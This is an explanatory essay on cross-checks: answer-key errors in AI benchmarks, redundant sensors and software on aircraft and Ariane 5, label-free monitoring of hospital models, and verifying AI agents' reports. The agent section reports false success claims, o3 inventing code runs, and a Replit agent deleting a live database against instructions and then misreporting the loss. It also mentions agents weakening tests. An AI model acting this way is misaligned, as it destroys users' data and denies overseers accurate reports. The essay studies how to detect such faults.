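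The choice of test cases can affect how accurate a model appears as much as the choice of reference. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the European Centre's physical model still beat several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models usually forecast values that were not extreme enough. Records are rare, so they hardly affect a model's average score for the year, but they are often the events people most need forecast correctly.

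### When the answer key is wrong

For most benchmark questions, nobody can take a measurement, so the reference is an answer that a person worked out.

As a model becomes more accurate, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its disagreements with the key. For example, if a key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a weak model that answers half the questions incorrectly, with errors unrelated to those in the key, will be right on about 25 of those 50 and wrong on 475 of the other 950. Leaving aside questions on which both are wrong, the key is at fault in 25 of 500 disagreements, or 5%. With the same key, a strong model that is wrong on 2% of questions will be right on 49 of the 50 and wrong on 19 of the 950, so the key is at fault in 49 of 68 disagreements, or 72%.

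The research organization Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in 2024. After a second review of randomly chosen problems, Epoch estimated that about one in 20 problems in the benchmark had an error. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of error, but the difference suggests that a second expert can easily overlook a mistake in a problem that would take days to solve. Checking a sample gives a good estimate only if the checkers can recognize errors.

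When a model and a key give different answers to a mathematics problem, experts can compare the two solutions, find the first step where they disagree, and test that step by itself, without having to decide which answer to trust. If the problem asks for the number of arrangements of 50 objects, for example, they can list every arrangement of four objects and see which formula gives the right count. They may find that the problem has two reasonable interpretations, in which case neither answer is wrong and the question needs rewriting.

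Programming benchmarks use tests instead of written answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Software developers screened the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 programming tasks that its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task and asked whether a programmer who did everything in the description could still fail the tests. They could answer this without deciding whether any particular model was right. At least 59.4% of the tasks had flawed tests. Most of these tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description did not mention. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that a programmer could not have known from the description. Other flawed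 tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

### The danger of rechecking only failures

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those that models often failed. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362.

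Those 362 might contain other flaws. A test that is too lenient will accept a wrong solution, so models will pass it and nobody will look at it again. A model can also pass an unfair test if it has seen the original solution and remembers the name of the required function. OpenAI found signs that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

Rechecking only failures also makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 40. Of those 40, the model answers 30 correctly, repeats the key's mistake on 6 and makes a different mistake on 4.

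| Questions rechecked | Model's score |
|---|---|
| None | 87.6% |
| Only those marked wrong | 90.6% |
| All | 90.0% |

With the original key, the model loses 30 points for correct answers and gains 6 for wrong ones. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong restores the 30 points but doesn't remove the 6. That excess is small here, but it grows if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. A comparison between models will also be unfair if the auditors recheck only one model's failures, since the other models may have lost points on different faulty questions.

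Edward Vendrow and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly avoided this problem when they revised GSM8K in 2025. They inspected the 219 questions, out of 1,319, on which at least one of several models disagreed with the answer key. They kept 99 unchanged, corrected the answers to 10 and removed 110, mostly because the wording was ambiguous. So just over half of the disputed questions were faulty, but few simply had a wrong answer. The revision also revealed a difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B. Each had made 45 errors by the old key, but by the new one Claude made 2 and Llama made 17.

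Auditors would also have to check a random sample of the undisputed questions to find those on which all the models agree with a wrong key. Where answers differ, reviewers should not know which came from the key, because they would tend to look harder for mistakes in the other answer.

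## Cross-checks in systems in service: aircraft, rockets, hospitals and AI agents

An auditor can spend weeks finding out whether a model or its answer key is wrong, but a flight computer that receives two different readings has to use one, combine them or stop, often within a second. Its designers must therefore choose the response in advance, without knowing which reading will be wrong.

The number of sources a system needs depends on their purpose. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics supervisor, explains in Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) that duplicate equipment can reveal a failure or keep a function running after a failure. Two sources are enough to reveal a failure, and the system can then switch the function off. To keep the function running, the system must also identify which source is wrong, usually by comparing the two with a third.

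### The Airbus A310 flap control

An airliner's slats and flaps are movable panels on the front and rear edges of its wings. Pilots extend them for take-off and landing to give the wings enough lift at low speed. The Airbus A310, which entered service in 1983, controls its slats and flaps with two different programs. As Knight and Leveson describe, the programs run on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compares their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the system disconnects.

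The delay is useful because the two processors don't run in step, so one may respond to the pilot's lever slightly before the other. A longer delay reduces false alarms but lets a wrong command continue for longer. If the flaps moved at 2° per second, for example, a half-second delay would allow 1° of wrong movement.

The designers did not need a third program to break ties, because pilots have backup procedures for flying and landing safely without the system. If the flaps are stuck, for example, pilots can usually land by approaching faster and using a longer runway. Swedish State Railways likewise used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the programs gave different results, which could delay trains needlessly but would seldom endanger them.

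Disconnecting a system is much riskier if people can't easily take over. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, disengaged the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The system had correctly detected the bad readings, but the startled crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died.

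### Ariane 5 and its identical backup

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's direction and speed. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. If the on-board computer detected a failure in the active unit, it would switch to the backup. On the first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) established that the backup had stopped one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit, for the same reason.

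Both units ran the same software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

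The failed calculation served no purpose in flight. It helped align the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because of an old Ariane 4 requirement for restarting the countdown.

The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down makes sense if a component burns out in one unit. But identical programs that receive nearly the same input fail together, so the backup gave no protection against a software error.

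A backup with different software might have saved the rocket, but this is not certain. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed their values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. A second team would have received the same incomplete specification and might have made the same assumption.

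A test with realistic data would have been more reliable. The Inquiry Board concluded that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding a unit simulated acceleration signals based on the predicted flight. They ran many simulations of the complete flight, but used software imitations in place of the real units, so a successful simulation gave no evidence that the real units would work.

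The Inquiry Board also suggested that the units could have continued to send their best estimates after the error. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends confining such errors to the task where they occur. The alignment task could then have stopped without also stopping navigation.

### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall, suddenly losing much of their lift. The Airbus A320 measures the angle with three small vanes on the fuselage, and its computers normally stop the pilot from exceeding a safe limit.

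On 27 November 2008 an A320 took off from Perpignan as XL Airways Germany flight 888T, before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. David and Sartorius (2011), two investigators at the French accident bureau, BEA, report in *Hands across the sea* that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors. Water got inside, and two of the three sensors froze at the same angle during cruise.

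The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 4,000 feet to demonstrate its stall protection. The protection did not activate, because the frozen sensors still showed a safe angle. A stall warning then sounded near the real stalling angle, which showed that the third sensor was working. The captain added thrust, but the computers changed to a more basic mode while the tail was still set to raise the nose. The nose rose to more than 50°, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

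The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew didn't know about the ice and lacked training for this kind of flight. The crew also improvised the test at a low altitude, which left little room to recover.

David and Sartorius show that the protections failed because of the two frozen sensors, but they don't explain how the computers treated the third. A report by the German accident bureau, BFU (2015), explains how two frozen sensors can have this effect on the closely related A321. Its computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject any that differs from it by more than a set limit. But as long as sensors 1 and 2 are accepted, the computers use only those two to control the aircraft and use the third only to check them.

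This check works badly if sensors 1 and 2 freeze at the same angle, *f*, while the third sensor correctly reads *x*. The average is then (2*f* + *x*)/3, which differs from the third sensor's reading by ⅔|*x* − *f*| and from each frozen sensor's reading by ⅓|*x* − *f*|. The working sensor is always twice as far from the average, so it reaches the limit first.

The BFU investigated an A321 flight that left Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board. During the climb, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°. The angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and it soon dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The computers still accepted all three sensors when the descent began, but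 they weren't using the third for control, so its correct reading didn't prevent the descent. They rejected the third sensor about a minute later.

The captain levelled off by pulling his control stick fully back, and the crew had to keep pulling for most of the next hour. A fault message referred to sensor 3. The crew switched off the unit that processed its data, but nothing changed, so they switched it back on. Technicians on the ground looked at all three readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the protection stopped and the aircraft handled normally again.

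A US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to fit A320-family aircraft with flight control computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. One possible method is a perturbation test, which checks whether a sensor's reading changes, as it should, when the nose rises and the speed falls. A frozen sensor's reading will stay the same, even if it agrees with a neighbouring sensor's.

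### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but its control function MCAS originally used only one of them on any flight. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. In October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high. In March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75° soon after take-off, while the right one showed about 15°. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. Comparing the two sensors on each aircraft could have exposed the error.

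Boeing had also meant every MAX to alert its pilots if the sensors differed by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds. But the software enabled the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update, but did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

A working alert might not have prevented either accident, because it would have informed the pilots without stopping MCAS. Indonesian investigators still listed its absence among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The same sensor had already given wrong readings on the previous flight, whose crew landed safely. Had an alert appeared on that flight, the crew could have reported it to maintenance staff, who might have checked the sensor.

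Lemme argues that each aircraft could have identified its faulty sensor without comparing it with another sensor. A sensor with a large constant error gives an obviously wrong angle during the take-off run, so a computer could have declared Lion Air's sensor faulty before the aircraft left the ground. On the Ethiopian flight, the sudden jump in the reading would have revealed the fault within seconds. These checks compare a reading with what is physically plausible, so they also work if two sensors fail together. They would miss a small error, and a test only for jumps would miss a sensor that froze at an ordinary angle.

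Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and switch itself off if they disagree. As on the A310, this approach is suitable because pilots can fly the aircraft without the system. Lemme notes that MCAS can still malfunction if both sensors fail at once.

### Monitoring a hospital model without labels

Hospitals use machine learning to predict, for example, which patients are likely to die soon and need closer attention. A model that was accurate in testing may be less accurate on different patients. Hospital staff can check its predictions against what happened to the patients, but this takes time, and for some predictions nobody records the outcome.

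Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, propose a warning that doesn't need outcomes. Their method, disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M), measures how often slightly different versions of a model disagree about new patients. It has three stages:

1. *Training.* The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. Drawing scores at random from this range gives alternative predictions, similar to second opinions from models that fit the training data.
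2. *Calibration.* A program selects a random batch of *m* patients whom the network did not see in training. It works out the network's main prediction for each, then draws *K* sets of alternative predictions. For each set, it calculates the share of patients whose alternative prediction differs from the main one, and it records the largest share, φ. It repeats this with many batches to learn which values of φ are normal.
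3. *Monitoring.* In service, the program calculates φ in exactly the same way for a batch of *m* new patients. It raises an alert if φ is at least as high as all but a fraction α of the values from calibration.

Suppose α is 5%, and φ was below 18% in 95% of the calibration batches. If φ is 24% for this week's patients, the program raises an alert. If the patients haven't changed, about one batch in 20 will still trigger an alert by chance. That is two or three false alarms a year with weekly batches and about 18 with daily ones.

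The table shows how often D3M and an earlier method, Detectron, raised an alert when data had changed enough to make a model less accurate. The tissue images come from the Camelyon17 collection, which includes slides from several hospitals.

| Test data | Method | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
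| Everyday photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue images | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Detectron did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons. D3M's main advantage is that it doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which helps because hospitals often can't share patient records. Its results varied a lot between runs on the heart disease records. D3M's averages include only runs that kept false alarms below the chosen limit, so a hospital that set it up once might get a worse result.

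Nguyen and colleagues then used GEMINI, a collection of hospital records, to test a model that predicted death within 14 days. The patient population changed gradually from 2017 onwards, but the model's accuracy hardly fell. D3M correctly stayed quiet, while methods that only measure how much the data have changed raised many alerts. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups that included patients over 85. Its accuracy fell, and D3M raised alerts more often as the share of older patients grew.

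The first result is more useful, because a monitor that reacts to every harmless change would soon become a nuisance. The second test is easy, since a hospital can notice a change in its patients' ages without a monitor. The researchers used stored records and created the harmful change themselves, so the experiments don't show how well D3M detects a natural decline in a working hospital. For this prediction, D3M could warn staff at most two weeks before they knew the real outcomes.

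D3M can detect a decline only if the patients' data change in a way that makes the alternative predictions disagree. Suppose a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia. If the model's inputs don't include the drug, the data for pneumonia patients will look the same as before, and the alternative predictions will agree as often as they used to. But the main prediction will overestimate the risk of death. The alternatives also share all but the last layer of one network, so a fault in the shared layers can cause errors in all of them. Occasional comparison with real outcomes is therefore still necessary.

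### AI agents' accounts of their own work

AI agents carry out tasks with software tools and then report what they did. An agent may write that it ran a set of tests and all of them passed. The agent's language model generates this sentence the same way it generates any other text, so the sentence is not a record of the event. The test program's log is much better evidence.

In April 2025, Transluce, an independent research laboratory, published examples of false reports it found while testing an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, it wrote that it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside the chat and copied the result into its answer. The list of the model's tools was enough to disprove this.

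In another case, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to change anything. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried and succeeded, which disproved the claim faster than checking logs would have.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 4.8% of o3's responses to typical ChatGPT requests and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses contained deceptive statements, such as claims to have completed work that the model had not done. Both models are now old, and OpenAI relied on an automated monitor that could make mistakes.

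A more recent test compared reported success with results in a working database. The software company EPAM Systems uses language models to convert code for Oracle databases into code for PostgreSQL, a rival system. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), who work for EPAM, checked 216 converted pieces against a real Oracle database and could show that 108, or 50%, were correct. The fact that code installed without an error message was often little evidence that it behaved like the original. Some of the other 108 pieces may also have been correct, and the result comes from one company and one task, so it is not a general error rate for models of 2026.

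Grynets and colleagues also tested agents that handle office tasks and counted how often an agent claimed success without any visible effect. Agents averaged 0.5 to 1.8 actual changes per run, depending on the model. To check the scoring method, they recommend running an agent that does nothing, because the method is faulty if that agent scores well.

Different claims require different records, and each record leaves some errors undetected:

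| Claim in the agent's report | Record to compare | Error the record may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | Output that the test program saved | The agent weakened the tests |
| The customer has received an email | Mail server's delivery log | The email contained wrong information |
| Only one file changed | Project's version history | The agent changed something outside the project |
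| The new database matches the old one | Results of the same queries on both | The databases differ in cases nobody queried |

The comparison has to go in both directions. Checking each claim in the agent's report against the log exposes invented actions, but not omitted ones. To find omissions, a user or program has to check whether the report mentions every important log entry. The log should also be stored where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise a single fault could affect both the report and the log, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the report is accurate.

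### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Even a good check will raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare enough. Suppose 2% of an agent's reports are false, and a checking program flags 90% of the false reports and 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it will flag 18 false ones and 49 true ones, so nearly three in four flags will be false alarms.

People start to ignore alarms when many of them are false. In a laboratory study in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If staff did the same with the checking program's flags, they would investigate 27% of them and catch about 5 of the 20 false reports, although the program had flagged 18. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals from medical devices required no action. It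 had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over three and a half years.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making a cross-check ignore small or brief differences. For example, the altitude alert on the Boeing 737-800 appears only if the two sides' altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for at least 5 seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. But a rule for ignoring brief differences can be faulty. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit was sending brief false peaks in the angle of attack. After each peak, the flight computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept a second peak that came at the end of that period. *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, a record from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes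 the revised software, which dropped the 1.2-second rule and added more checks on the three sensors.

Whether to stop after an alarm depends on the harm from stopping as well as the chance of an error. Let *p* be the probability that the system is wrong, *H* the harm if it continues while wrong, and *S* the harm from stopping. Stopping is better if *p* × *H* is greater than *S*, that is, if *p* is greater than *S*/*H*. If landing without the flap system does a thousandth as much harm as a dangerous flap movement, the system should disconnect whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%. For the last working inertial unit on a rocket, stopping does as much harm as the worst error, so *S*/*H* is 1. Continuing with a poor estimate can't be worse than shutting down, which supports the Inquiry Board's suggestion.

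Checking also takes time and money. Grynets and colleagues used language models to judge the converted database code, and 1,802 calls to these judges cost more than twice as much as the conversion. When they repeated the test, a judge that compared meanings changed its verdict on 16.2% of items, even with the temperature set to zero. A company that investigates every rejection will therefore spend some of its effort on rejections caused by the judge's inconsistency.

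### Deciding which machine is wrong

If a system can't resolve a disagreement, it leaves the decision to a person, who needs to know what disagrees. ATSB (2019) found that one Airbus alert could mean disagreeing readings of either airspeed or angle of attack, but didn't indicate which. If wrong airspeed readings had returned to normal by the time a crew followed the procedure, the crew could conclude that the angle-of-attack readings were at fault.

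One fault can also cause several alarms. The Boeing 737 uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so one bad angle-of-attack sensor can make all three readings differ between the captain's and first officer's sides, and the crew then seem to have three problems. BEA describes a crew in this position whose altitude readings differed by 2,000 feet and whose speeds differed by 30 to 40 knots. The pilots worked out that the right-hand display was wrong, then checked the left-hand speed again before relying on it.

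They had time to do this during a stable cruise. The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft were close to the ground, with a false stall warning sounding and MCAS pushing the nose down. In the case of the A321 from Bilbao, technicians on the ground suggested the right explanation, and they could study the three readings without having to fly the aircraft. A designer who intends people to settle disagreements therefore has to give them enough time, as well as information from a source that is not in dispute.

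An AI agent that is about to delete files can usually pause without much harm while a person reads the log. But if a company asks its staff to approve hundreds of such actions a day, they may begin to approve them without looking. Requiring approval only for actions that can't be undone would give staff more time to check each one.

### What service records can show

Records from working systems include conditions that laboratory tests leave out. The suppliers of the A320's sensors had tested them for leaks, but the sensors were installed differently in those tests than on the aircraft. An accident led investigators to study what happens when workers rinse an aircraft with unprotected sensors. Records also show how often alarms occur and, if someone investigates each one, how many are false.

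Much less is known about errors that cause no alarm. If both A310 programs made the same mistake, their outputs would agree, and only a visible malfunction would reveal the error. Knight and Leveson cite a report that engineers had found shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe. This shows that such faults occurred in working systems as well as in student programs, but it does not show how often they caused failures in service.

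A long record without accidents is also limited evidence that a system is safe. If a system completes *n* flights without failing, and the flights are independent and alike, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A million safe flights would rule out only rates above about three in a million. It would also be hard to tell how much of the safety was due to the cross-check, because no comparable aircraft flew without it.

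Engineers can learn more by recording minor failures. After the A321 incident, the BFU collected airline data on how often single sensors had frozen in flight, to estimate how likely a similar incident was. Suppose each sensor freezes on one flight in 100,000. If the three froze independently, two would freeze on the same flight about once in 3.3 billion flights. But sensors on the same aircraft are exposed to the same rain, cold and cleaning, so the real rate could be far higher. Records of single failures need enough detail to show whether the failures have a common cause.

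A system's good record may not predict how well it will work after the system or its surroundings change. The software in Ariane 5's inertial units had worked well on Ariane 4, and engineers kept the unnecessary alignment task partly because they did not want to alter a successful program. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory. Companies that use AI agents often change both the model and its tasks within months, so a low rate of false reports from last year's agent may be a poor guide to this year's.
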